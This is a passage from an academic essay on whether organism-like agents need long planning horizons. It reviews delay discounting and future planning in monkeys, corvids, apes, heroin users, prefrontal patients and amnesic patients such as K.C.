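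I think the evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that these tasks can greatly exaggerate discounting than the idea that animals hardly discount at all. Kane et al. (2019) found that rats foraging in patches preferred quick rewards. The rats left a patch earlier if they had to wait for food after deciding to collect it, even though the overall reward rate was the same. Animals also take some account of what happens after a reward. In *Effects of intertrial reinforcers on self-control choice* (Mazur, 1994), extra food between trials made pigeons more likely to choose the smaller, sooner reward, especially when the extra food came more often. The results fitted a model in which everything that follows a choice affects it, but later events affect it less.

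Misjudging the wait also can't explain all the differences between species. Stevens and colleagues compared their monkeys' choices with a short-sighted rule that counts only the delay and the time spent eating. A marmoset took 8.3 seconds to eat two pellets and 18.5 to eat six, so under this rule it should have been indifferent between them when the delay for six was about 6.6 seconds. The marmosets waited more than twice as long. Stevens and colleagues concluded that marmosets have a longer time horizon than tamarins, which seemed to follow the rule.

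The result for tamarins is less certain. The paper predicts an indifference point of 8.6 seconds for them, close to the observed 7.9, but putting their average eating times into its formula gives about 5.3. The two predictions may differ because of how the researchers averaged across animals. If 5.3 is more accurate, the tamarins also waited longer than the short-sighted rule predicts.

Chimpanzees are a clearer exception. The bonobos could have been maximising their food over the whole session, but the chimpanzees waited too long even for that. An animal that overlooked the time after its food would wait too little, so something else must explain the chimpanzees' extra patience.

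### What a waiting time can tell us

When a chimpanzee waits two minutes for four more grape halves, food two minutes away must have influenced its choice, so rewards can affect an animal's behavior from at least as far off as it will wait for them. But that delay need not be a planning horizon. The marmosets and tamarins went through 15 to 32 sessions of ten choices each, and the delay changed by at most a second from one session to the next. After a hundred or more choices, a monkey could have learned how good each tool was, with the delay already reflected in that value, and could choose without imagining the cover opening and the six pellets behind it.

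Refusing to wait doesn't show the limit of how far ahead an agent can plan. The people who turned down four extra peanuts could easily imagine two minutes passing, and most of them probably had plans for the following week. *Domain specificity of intertemporal choice* (Stevens et al., 2016) compared pinyon jays' patience in this kind of choice with their food storing. How patiently a jay chose between one pellet now and three later was unrelated to how it stored food. A single number for a jay's patience would therefore be misleading, let alone a single number for its planning horizon.

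If the tamarins' k of 0.25 measures how they value food in general, a pellet a minute away would keep about 6% of its value and one an hour away about 0.1%. Tamarins would then be organisms that give almost no weight to food later in the day, so valuing the distant future could not be a condition of being organism-like. If the critics of the task are right, we don't know how tamarins value later food and can't use them as a counterexample. Either way, we can't tell from the experiments whether a tamarin represents a future event, so we can't use them to decide whether organisms must do that.

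The people who answered the questionnaire about money, unlike the animals in any of the experiments, had not experienced the delays in earlier trials. To decide whether to wait 150 days for $59, they had to rely on some idea of what such a delay would be like. The pigeons and monkeys had experienced their delays repeatedly and could choose well without any such idea.

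## Scrub-jays, ravens and apes that prepare for a later need

Some animals store food months before they eat it, even though they won't wait a minute for food in a laboratory. Eurasian jays and Clark's nutcrackers survive a long, harsh season mainly on food they hid the season before, according to *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. Hibernating animals store energy as fat. A ground squirrel born in spring fattens up over the summer, before it has ever experienced a winter, and then hibernates.

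Getting fat helps a young ground squirrel months later, just as burying nuts helps other squirrels, but the animal doesn't need to know that. It can get fat by eating when it is hungry, as long as its appetite rises at the right time of year. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* notes that scrub-jays store food even if getting it back never rewards them for storing it, and that they sometimes store stones.

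The same study varied how long the jays had to wait before they could recover their food, from 7 minutes to 49 hours. The birds showed no preference for the shorter delays. They may have been extremely patient, valuing food two days away as much as food an hour away, or, as the researchers point out, they may have had no idea of the delays at all. So a jay's hoarding doesn't reveal its planning horizon or how much it values later food.

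### Acting for a need the animal doesn't have

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is that animals other than humans cannot prepare for a need they don't currently have (Zentall, 2025, *Episodic memory in animals?*). The hypothesis is about needs, not lengths of time. An elephant that walks all day to a waterhole isn't a counterexample if it was thirsty when it set off, but an elephant that had just drunk its fill and carried water along for the next day would be.

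A good test must therefore give the animal a present need that differs from its later one. The animal must not have earned rewards for the preparation itself, or it could be acting from habit. The task should also be one for which its species has no special instinct. The first trial matters most, because on later trials the animal may only be repeating what worked.

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a "spoon test", based on a folktale about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes the animal version. The animal first sees an apparatus that needs a tool. Later, in a different place, it must pick up the right tool and keep it for when it might be needed.

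### Breakfast for scrub-jays

*Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes a 2007 experiment in which Raby and colleagues gave eight western scrub-jays a chance to store the next day's breakfast. The jays first got to know two rooms, one where they reliably found breakfast in the morning and one where they found none. During this training they had only powdered food, which they couldn't store, so they had no chance to learn that storing food in a particular room was useful. Then, on a single evening and without warning, the researchers gave them whole food items that they could store in either room.

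The birds weren't hungry at the time. On average, they put 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. If jays had no preference, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. In another experiment, the jays stored more of a particular food where that food would be missing the next morning.

These controls don't rule out a simpler explanation. A jay could follow the rule "store food where you have gone without it", which uses only past experience. The same rule applied to each kind of food would explain the second result. To test whether jays plan or follow this rule, researchers could let a jay go without breakfast in a room for ten mornings, then show it that breakfast will be there tomorrow. The jay would still store food there if it were following the rule, but not if it were planning for the next morning.

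The result may also not hold for other jays. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that it did not replicate in Canada jays.

Animals tire of a food they have just eaten a lot of, and other experiments use this to test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly. To meet its later need, a jay that is full of one food now, but will be full of another when it recovers its stores, should store the food it currently doesn't want. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, says that scrub-jays and Eurasian jays appear to plan for such needs, and calls this clear evidence against the hypothesis. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis disagree, arguing that the scrub-jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

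Even if the jays did prefer it, their ability might work only for storing food. Such an ability would still refute the hypothesis as stated, but it would be weak evidence that jays can plan in general. Experiments with tools are a better test of general planning, and researchers had already run one with apes.

### Apes that carried tools away and back

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested apes in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to Scientific American, they first trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit from an apparatus. Lind (2018) describes the next steps in *What can associative learning do for planning?* With the apparatus blocked, the ape could choose between a working tool and three useless objects. It then went to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed everything it had left behind. After an hour, it could return and use the tool,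 but only if it had taken the tool to the waiting room and brought it back.

The apes did this more often than expected by chance. They also did it when the delay was 14 hours, and when they couldn't see the apparatus while choosing.

In a fourth experiment, an ape that brought back the right tool got a reward without having to use it. An ape that carries tools only because doing so earns food should do well here, but the apes brought the tool back on only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call took this as evidence that the apes in the other experiments had planned. Lind replies that the connection between tool and reward was less clear in this version, so the apes might have found it harder to learn. Science News' *Mental Leap* describes the control differently and says that the researchers kept removing the grapes, so there was no reason to bring the tool. In that case, both a planner and an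 animal whose habit had stopped earning food would leave the tool behind.

Critics also noticed that none of the apes secured the tool against loss or hid it from competitors, and that they often lost it, as *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* reports. I would expect an animal that knew it would need a tool tomorrow to take better care of it, though people also often lose things they know they will need.

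Similar doubts apply to bartering. In *Great apes can defer exchange*, chimpanzees and orangutans kept an object and later exchanged it with a person for food. This contradicted an earlier study that Suddendorf and Corballis had cited as evidence of poor foresight. But the researchers grant that, after so much training, the apes might have picked the object only because it had often brought a reward.

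### Five ravens

Ravens store food, but they don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore tested five ravens on tool use and bartering. Four birds did each task, and three did both. In the tool task, the birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus to release food. In the bartering task, they learned to give a person a particular token for food. They also learned that certain other objects were useless.

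In the first experiment, a raven saw the baited apparatus but had no stone, and then watched the researchers take the apparatus away. An hour later, in a different place, the raven could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The researchers brought the apparatus back 15 minutes later. In later versions, the tray also held a piece of food that was less attractive than the food the raven could earn by waiting. The table lists the results in the order that Lind says the experiments took place.

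| Wait before using the object | Food on the tray? | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons to think this was planning. All the ravens chose the right object on their first trial in each task they did, before they could have learned from the test. They also chose it more often when they could use it at once than when they had to wait 15 minutes, which suggests they took the delay into account. If they had merely liked the stone, they should have chosen it equally often in both cases.

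Neither argument is decisive. The ravens had already earned food with the stone and with the token before the first trial of the test. The experiment without a wait came last, after the birds had earned many more rewards.

Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf objected in 2017 that this kind of learning could explain the ravens' choices. Lind then tested that idea with a computer model.

### How a stone becomes valuable

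Lind's model keeps two kinds of memory. One is the value v of doing something in a given situation, such as picking up a stone. The other is the value w of the situation or object itself. After each step, both move a fraction α of the way towards the value of whatever came next:

change in v = α(u + w′ − v)

change in w = α(u + w′ − w)

Here u is the inborn value of what came next, and w′ is its learned value. The inborn value is high for food and zero for a stone. The w′ term lets value spread backwards from food to the apparatus and then to the stone, although neither object is edible.

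Take Lind's settings of α = 0.2 and food worth 6, let both learned values start at zero, and ignore the small cost of acting. The values then grow like this:

| Rewarded training trials | Value of the apparatus | Value of the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 35 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

After 35 trials, the number of training trials the ravens had with the token, the object's value is almost as high as that of the food it leads to. Lind gave the less attractive food a value of 2, and the model picks the object over that food about 98% of the time. It does so only because the object has the higher value, though the choice looks like resisting temptation for the sake of a later reward.

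The model also handles the 17-hour delay without ever representing the apparatus coming back. It learned during training that the stone is valuable, and long-term memories of this kind don't fade overnight. When the apparatus returns, the model does what it has learned to do with a stone and an apparatus.

Lind simulated 500 virtual subjects in each study and reproduced the main results, including the ravens' better performance than the apes' and the improvement when there was no wait. A simpler model without w failed because it could learn only from rewards that came immediately after an action. The full model chose the stone less often than the real ravens did, and it fitted Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment worst. The model doesn't cover food storing, so it doesn't explain the scrub-jay results.

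Lind is right to conclude only that we can't rule out learning as a full explanation. A model that fits the results doesn't show that ravens work the same way, and Lind had to guess how much more the birds liked one food than the other. But the burden of proof now falls on those who claim that ravens use foresight. Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn tendency. Lind's model meets that definition without representing any future, so meeting it doesn't require foresight.

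### When looking ahead pays

If learned habits can do this much, it isn't obvious why any animal would evolve the ability to plan. Two sets of simulations suggest that the answer depends on the animal's surroundings and body.

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated prey that had to cross a grid to safety while a predator chased it. One version planned each move by first simulating its possible moves and the predator's likely responses. The other acted from habit, following whole routes that had worked before.

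Habit worked as well as planning in open surroundings, because the best escape was usually the same, along the edge. The same was true in very cluttered surroundings, where few routes were available. Planning was clearly better only in patchy surroundings between these extremes, a little like a savanna, where the prey could hide behind obstacles and had several good options. Even there, the advantage depended on seeing far. When the researchers shortened the prey's sight, planning did no better than habit had done with long sight.

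Mugan and MacIver connect this to the move from water to land about 380 million years ago, which let vertebrates see about a hundred times farther. A fish often sees a predator only when the predator is about to strike, so a fast reflex is more useful than a plan. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (2024) gives a similar account of fish, whose brains have a special pathway for fast escapes.

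The planning prey looked only about six moves ahead, although safety was at least fourteen moves away. It could consider up to 5,000 states, and with four possible moves at each step, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences of six moves. To examine every sequence of fourteen moves, it would have had to consider about 268 million. The prey didn't need to plan the whole way or all the time. Prey that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas, and otherwise relied on habit, survived about as often as prey that always planned.

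The comparison underrates habit, though, because the habit-driven prey followed its chosen route to the end even if the predator was standing on it. Real habits are more responsive. A fairer comparison would include prey that used learned values like Lind's to react to the predator's current position. The planner also had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behavior, which few animals have.

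Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022), in *The Introspective Agent*, trained a predator instead. They varied how fast it moved, how far it saw and how well it "planned", then counted how many prey it caught in 10,000 steps. At average speed, the results were:

| Sight | Low planning (γ = 0.90) | Middle (γ = 0.93) | High planning (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 74 |
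| Long | 66 | 118 | 132 |

For a predator with short sight, better planning made almost no difference. Speed still helped: with planning set high, the fastest predator caught 2.36 times as many prey as the slowest. With long sight, it caught almost seven times as many. Planning helped most at medium speeds. Pratt and colleagues suggest that a very fast predator doesn't need to plan and a very slow one can't catch the prey anyway. When they subtracted energy for each ability, with a large amount for sight, the best design had short sight and little planning, much like a fish.

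But "planning" here means the discount factor (γ in the table), much as in the work of Samiei and colleagues. The trained predator had some memory and predicted where the prey was, but it didn't run through possible futures as Mugan and MacIver's prey did. So the simulation shows when it helps to learn from distant rewards, not when it helps to look ahead. We also can't say that a better body is worth more than better planning in general, because a 40% increase in speed and a change in γ from 0.90 to 0.99 can't be measured in a common unit.

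Both models still help explain how an animal could function well without long-range planning. Planning takes time and energy, and it may bring little benefit in open water or thick cover.

### Telling a plan from an instinct or a habit

An instinct, a learned habit and a plan can all lead an animal to store food or keep a tool. They come apart when researchers change what the animal knows about the future:

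| Change | Instinct | Learned habit | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal has no relevant experience | It prepares anyway | It doesn't prepare | It prepares only if it has other information about what is coming |
| The later task now calls for a different tool | It does the same as before | It takes the tool that has earned the most | It takes the right tool the first time |
| The later task no longer happens | It continues | It stops after enough failures | It stops as soon as it finds out |

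Suppose ravens learn to use a stone in one box and a stick in another, and get the same amount of food with each. They then see for the first time that the stone's box is broken, and an hour later they choose a tool for the next day. Because both tools have brought equal amounts of food, habit wouldn't favor either, but a raven that plans would take the stick. If eight ravens each made one choice, the probability that all eight would take the stick by chance is 1 in 256. Even that result wouldn't prove that they planned, because seeing the broken box might make the stone itself less attractive.

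Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, used a design that goes some way towards this. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Boeckle and colleagues, who include the critic Suddendorf, conclude that the crows could plan for specific future events. This is stronger evidence of planning than choices that a general liking for one tool could explain, but the crows had learned the sequence beforehand, so they may also have learned which object goes with which apparatus.

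A different experiment tests whether an animal can prepare for two possible futures at once. An experimenter drops food into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it falls out of one of two openings. Four-year-old children immediately covered both openings with their hands, but two-year-olds and great apes covered only one, although later studies of primates have given mixed results. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) tested twelve elephants in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* Eight covered both openings at least once, but only one did so consistently, and even she did it in only 89 of her 299 solo trials.

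This failure has little to do with a short horizon, since the food fell within seconds. An elephant might be able to think about tomorrow without being able to consider two ways it could go. It may also have had no good reason to cover both openings, since it could catch half the food by always covering the same one.

*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that rats and rhesus macaques appear to fail tests of preparing for a later need, while squirrel monkeys succeed. A failed test is weak evidence that an animal lacks an ability, because the animal may not have understood the task or cared about the reward. But suppose rhesus macaques can't prepare for tomorrow's hunger while they are full. They would still find food, heal their wounds and stay alive for decades, so they would be organisms without a long planning horizon, and the long-horizon claim would be false. The represented-future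 claim could still be true, because a macaque may well picture the fruit it is about to reach even if it can't picture tomorrow.

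## People who give the future little weight

Most people can prepare for tomorrow's hunger, but some seem to care very little about next month. Heroin users are one of the best-studied examples. They are clearly alive and able to act, so they may be a counterexample to the claim that an organism-like agent needs a long planning horizon. That depends on how little weight they give the future, and on whether they can't look ahead or can but don't act on what they foresee.

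### A thousand dollars, now or later

Madden, Petry and colleagues (1997), in *Impulsive and Self-Control Choices in Opiate-Dependent Patients and Non-Drug-Using Control Participants*, asked people dependent on opioids to choose between an imaginary $1,000 after a delay and a smaller sum immediately. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum until the person had no preference, and repeated this for seven delays from one week to 25 years. People who didn't use drugs, matched for age, gender, education and IQ, were offered the same choices. The opioid-dependent group discounted the delayed money significantly more. This group also chose between a smaller amount of heroin immediately and the amount $1,000 would buy after a delay, and discounted heroin more steeply than money.

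Someone who hopes to have quit heroin by next year has a good reason to put a low value on heroin that arrives then, so the heroin result need not be a sign of recklessness.

In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) asked 56 heroin users and 60 controls of similar age to choose between a smaller sum immediately ($11 to $80) and a larger sum ($25 to $85) after one week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving the money they had chosen on one of the trials. On average, the heroin users' discount rates were twice those of the controls.

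A more recent comparison, *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine*, found a similar gap, with an average k of 0.084 in people dependent on opioids and 0.045 in healthy controls. If k is per day, the usual unit for such questionnaires, the hyperbolic formula gives these values:

| Delay | Value kept at k = 0.084 (opioid group) | Value kept at k = 0.045 (controls) |
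|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 63% | 76% |
| 30 days | 28% | 43% |
| 180 days | 6% | 11% |
| 1 year | 3% | 6% |

Even at the opioid group's average rate, a reward a week away keeps most of its value. The controls' figures are also surprisingly low. Many people who would give up 94% of a sum to avoid waiting a year for it presumably pay into pensions, so k can't measure how much they care about their future as a whole.

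The groups also overlapped a lot. In the opioid group, the standard deviation of k was as large as the average. People dependent on cannabis or nicotine didn't differ significantly from the controls, and *Time Preference, Time Discounting, and Smoking Decisions* (Khwaja, Silverman and Sloan, 2006) found very steep discounting of money over one year in both smokers and nonsmokers. However, *Observed and Normative Discount Functions in Addiction and other Diseases* cites an extensive review by MacKillop and colleagues that found strong evidence that people with addictive behaviour discount more.

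### Nine days and five years

How far ahead people look is a separate question from how much weight they give the future. To try to measure this, Petry, Bickel and Arnett (1998), in *Shortened time horizons and insensitivity to future consequences in heroin addicts*, compared 59 people who didn't use drugs with 34 heroin users at a clinic that prescribed buprenorphine, an opioid that relieves withdrawal. The heroin users scored lower on a questionnaire about orientation to the future. When asked to predict future events, they were less likely to mention distant ones or to put events in a systematic order.

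In *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, Chen, Wang and Fan (2026) describe the task as listing ten events and saying when each would probably happen. They give the average range as about nine days for heroin users and about five years for healthy people.

That is a ratio of about 200 to 1, while the discount rates differed by about 2 to 1, so the two tasks can hardly be measuring the same thing. These people could also think further ahead than nine days. Someone who has just started treatment may have a lot to deal with this week and mention that first.

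How much people think about the future can be almost unrelated to how much they value it. In surveys of smokers in four countries, *The Predictive Utility of Valuing the Future for Smoking Cessation* found a correlation of only 0.04 between the two measures, and people who thought more about the future unexpectedly discounted it very slightly more. They were also more likely to plan to quit (a correlation of 0.25), but discounting had almost no relation to such plans (0.01).

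Vividly imagining the future does seem to change how people value it, though. In experiments, participants describe a specific future event, such as a holiday next month, and then think about it while choosing between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. Chen and colleagues list 21 comparisons in people who used cigarettes, cannabis, cocaine or alcohol, and discounting fell in 17 of them. So most of these groups could imagine a future event when asked, and doing so affected their choices.

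None of the 21 comparisons tested heroin users, who may find it harder to imagine their own futures. *Episodic foresight deficits in long-term opiate users* tested 48 of them on this and found deficits. But a simpler prompt may help. *Explicating potential opportunity cost improves intertemporal decision-making in male heroin abstainers* spelled out what the men would give up with each option, using wording like "$10 today and nothing next month, or nothing today and $20 next month". The men then made better choices, much as rhesus monkeys did when a signal showed them the wait after their food.

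### Which comes first

Chen and colleagues find better evidence that steep discounting leads people to use drugs than that drugs cause a lasting increase in discounting. Studies that followed teenagers over time found that those who discounted more went on to use more drugs. Most of the changes researchers have found in drug users' discounting are temporary effects of intoxication, withdrawal or stress.

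*Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* reviews an experiment from *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin* (Giordano, Bickel and Loewenstein, 2002). Thirteen people in treatment chose between immediate and delayed rewards two hours after a dose of buprenorphine and again five days after a dose, when it had worn off. They discounted both delayed money and delayed heroin more steeply after five days. Another 13 people started the study but didn't continue because they failed urine tests or didn't come back, so the result may not hold for people who find it harder to stay off heroin. As the review's title indicates, deprivation in general, including hunger, has no consistent effect on discounting.

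*Neurocognitive Impulsivity in Opiate Users at Different Lengths of Abstinence* found that former users also discount the future more than controls, whether they stopped recently or longer ago. This could mean that they were impatient before they used heroin, or that heroin did lasting harm.

Siblings who haven't used heroin can help separate these explanations, because they share much of a user's background. In *Commonalities and differences in trait-like, risky, and utilitarian decision-making styles*, both heroin users and their siblings procrastinated more and took more risks than unrelated people, which suggests that these traits run in families. Only the users made decisions less carefully, which may be an effect of heroin. These tests didn't measure discounting, however. The answer may also differ between drugs, since Ahn and Vassileva (2016) note that an impulsive temperament predicts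 heavier use of stimulants but not of heroin.

Poverty could produce the same choices in someone who cares a lot about her future. Suppose a woman owes $25 to a lender who adds 20% a week. In eight weeks she will owe $107. If a researcher offers her $25 now or $100 in eight weeks, she should take the $25 and pay off the debt. The researcher would conclude that her k is at least 0.054 per day, above the controls' average in the table, although she chose what would leave her better off in eight weeks. In the smoking surveys, people under financial stress discounted more steeply but also thought about the future more, as we would expect if many of them were in her position.

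Madden and colleagues matched their groups for education and IQ but don't list income, so poverty may explain part of the difference they found. Uncertainty may explain some of it too. People who often haven't received what they were promised have reason to doubt that a payment will arrive in six months, and Chen and colleagues accept that discounting may partly reflect an uncertain environment.

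Poverty is unlikely to explain everything. In surveys of more than 15,000 people in five countries, *Time perspective as a predictor of smoking status* found that 66% of non-smokers and 57% of smokers were future-oriented, and a difference remained after controlling for income and education. But the surveys measured whether people considered long-term consequences, not how steeply they discounted the future, and most of the smokers were future-oriented too.

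### Four decks of cards

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, can leave people intelligent but unable to manage their lives. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes a patient, E.V.R., who did well on tests of memory and reasoning but kept making decisions that harmed him and didn't learn from them.

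They designed a card game to reproduce the problem in a laboratory. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Every card pays something, and some cards also carry a penalty:

| Decks | Payment per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
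| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Bechara and colleagues tested E.V.R., six similar patients, 44 healthy people and nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy people tried all the decks, took more from A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. The nine people with other brain damage did equally well. E.V.R. and the similar patients kept going back to A and B, and E.V.R. did no better when he played again a month and six months later.

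After a large loss, the patients avoided the deck it came from for a while, as healthy people did, but then returned to it. In another version of the game, the penalties came first and the rewards later, and the immediate penalties influenced the patients more than the delayed rewards. The patients therefore weren't simply greedy or indifferent to losses, and Bechara and colleagues concluded that they had a "myopia" for the future, whether it was good or bad.

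The game is a flawed test of that conclusion because a player can win without caring about the future. The average card in decks A and B loses $25, and the average card in C and D gains $25. A player who had learned these averages but cared only about the next card, with a discount factor of zero, would choose C or D every time. The game therefore also tests whether people can learn from a mixture of gains and losses, and whether they can give up a deck that looked good at first.

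In 2005, the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this criticism by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks produced losses early on. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. This suggests that their main difficulty was in reversing a first impression, not in caring about the future. This difficulty can't be a general inability to change course, though, because E.V.R. scored perfectly on a test in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning.

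Some healthy people also play badly. *Decision-making in stimulant and opiate addicts in protracted abstinence* reports that former heroin and amphetamine users preferred deck B, but that healthy participants in another study also preferred it throughout the game. So the heroin users who won less money than the controls in Petry and colleagues' study of the same game may have been learning differently rather than caring less about later losses.

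Even if the patients neglect the future, they can apparently still represent it. Bechara and colleagues cite earlier work in which such patients could think of possible actions and their outcomes as well as anyone else. In a later paper, *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), the group measured small changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, a sign of emotional arousal, in seven patients and twelve controls. The patients might know what an action would lead to, but they lacked the bodily response that normally comes before a risky choice.

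### What impulsive people can refute

Being an organism doesn't vary with the discount rate k. Giordano's volunteers discounted the future more steeply over the five days after a dose, and less steeply again after the next dose, but they were breathing, eating and healing throughout. If being organism-like required giving the distant future a lot of weight, they would have become less organism-like over those five days and more so after the next dose, which is absurd. We can therefore reject any version of the long-horizon claim that is about how much an agent values its distant future.

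The argument is weaker against the claim that an organism-like agent must be able to plan far ahead. A man who takes $20 today instead of $60 in six months may still be able to plan six months ahead. Bacteria are better counterexamples because they presumably never had that ability.

Impulsive people are not counterexamples to the claim that an organism-like agent must represent the future. Someone buying heroin has to arrange money, a seller and a way of getting there before the drug has any effect. In *Heroin delay discounting and impulsivity*, participants chose between heroin now and up to 30 bags after delays of 3 to 96 hours, a choice that requires some idea of the next four days. Giordano's 13 volunteers stayed in a study for eight weeks, and the researchers would have removed anyone who failed two urine tests.

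*Lived Time Disturbances of Drug Addiction Therapy Newcomers* relays the view that people in extreme cases of heroin addiction may experience a present without any future. Taken literally, this would make them counterexamples to the represented-future claim too, but it describes how life feels. Someone for whom next year feels unreal may still expect a drug to work in the next minute. In the less extreme first-person accounts in *Temporal Experience in Addiction and Recovery*, many users struggled to describe their future or to picture themselves without addiction, but some decided to stop because they thought about dying or about trouble that was coming soon. People who cannot picture their own future because of amnesia are a harder test of the claim.

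### Frankfurt's wanton

People who live for the moment are organisms and agents, but they may seem to lack something important. Harry Frankfurt offers one account of it in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). People have desires, such as wanting a drug, and can also have desires about those desires, such as wanting the craving not to move them to act. Frankfurt calls an agent a "wanton" if it has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it to act. He thinks that very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires are wantons.

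Frankfurt compares two addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, so when he takes the drug he feels moved by a force other than his own will. The other may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Both take the drug and both are agents, but only the first is a person in Frankfurt's sense, because he cares which desire he acts on, even though he fails to act on the one he prefers.

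This difference has little to do with the planning horizon. Frankfurt allows that a wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants, so a wanton could save for three years to buy a boat without asking whether he wants that desire to move him. And a woman who thinks only about the next ten minutes could spend them wishing not to act on her craving. To show that heroin users are wantons, we would need evidence about what they want to want, which a discount rate doesn't provide.

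Heyman (2017) thinks that many addicts are not wantons. He argues that addicts pass Frankfurt's test for free will if they don't want to desire drugs and manage to stop craving them, and he reports that dependence on illegal drugs typically ends after about four to six years. This is good evidence that many people can stop, but weaker evidence about why they stopped, since a wanton might also quit if drugs became too expensive or if he came to want something else more.

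## People who cannot picture their own future

An agent can be organism-like without being able to picture its own future. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a 30-year-old man whom researchers call K.C. could not remember any event from his life or say what he would be doing the next day. He was still organism-like, and he went on eating, sleeping and talking to researchers until he died in 2014. He may have represented the future in some other way, so it is less clear whether he is also a counterexample to the represented-future claim.

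### An empty room

The psychologist Endel Tulving, who proposed the spoon test, interviewed K.C. for a 1985 paper that calls him N.N. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reprints part of the conversation. Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing tomorrow, and after 15 seconds K.C. said he didn't know. He could repeat the question, so he hadn't forgotten it. He said his mind was blank and compared this to being told to find a chair in an empty room.

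K.C. had lost his episodic memory, the memory of particular events in his life. He kept most of the semantic memory, or general knowledge, that he had before the accident, including facts about himself. He knew when he was born, that he had finished high school and that his brother had died. His IQ was average. The accident had damaged several parts of his brain, including both hippocampi, which are important for memory.

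According to *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022), the amnesic patient K.C. led Tulving to suggest that people need to remember past events to imagine future ones. One explanation is that we build imagined events out of remembered pieces. To picture dinner with a friend on Friday, you might combine her face, a restaurant you both know and the soup you had there last time. K.C. would have had no such memories to combine. Another amnesic patient, H.M., had similar trouble. When someone asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial", according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*.

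The difficulty may be with imagining detailed scenes in general, rather than the future in particular. People with damage to the hippocampus often struggle even with scenes that have no date, such as a day on an invented beach. Not everyone with amnesia has this difficulty. An earlier study had found that H.C., who has had amnesia since childhood, was poor at imagining the future. But Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem (2011), in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, found that she did it as well as healthy people, and suggested that the earlier tests had underestimated her.

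### Choosing money ten years away

Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012), in *Future decision‐making without episodic mental time travel*, found that K.C. discounted later money about as steeply and as consistently as healthy people, although he couldn't imagine using it or explain why he preferred to wait. This suggests that people can value a later reward without picturing what they will do with it.

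Kwan's doctoral dissertation, *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (2015), compared K.C. and five other people with amnesia to 20 healthy people. Participants chose between imaginary sums now and $100 or $2,000 after delays of one week to ten years. Like Madden and colleagues, Kwan adjusted the immediate sum to estimate how much the delayed money was worth to each person.

Kwan also gave each man single words as prompts and asked him to imagine events in his own future, then counted the details that belonged to each event. The table gives her results as standard deviations above or below the average for healthy people. In the two money columns, a negative score means steeper discounting.

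| Person | Detail in imagined future events | Value of later $100 | Value of later $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | −2.68 | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| D.A. | −1.65 | +0.84 | +0.18 |
| D.G. | −2.46 | −0.31 | −0.55 |
| L.D. | −0.89 | −0.57 | +0.69 |
| B.L. | −1.43 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| S.N. | −2.07 | −0.66 | −0.35 |

K.C. imagined the future in the least detail, but he discounted later money slightly less than the average healthy person. As a group, the six men discounted at close to the normal rate, with average scores of −0.11 for the $100 and +0.04 for the $2,000. L.D. is the weakest example because his imagination was only a little below average. The imagination scores were also based on a different comparison group of 16 people, who were older than the patients and mostly women.

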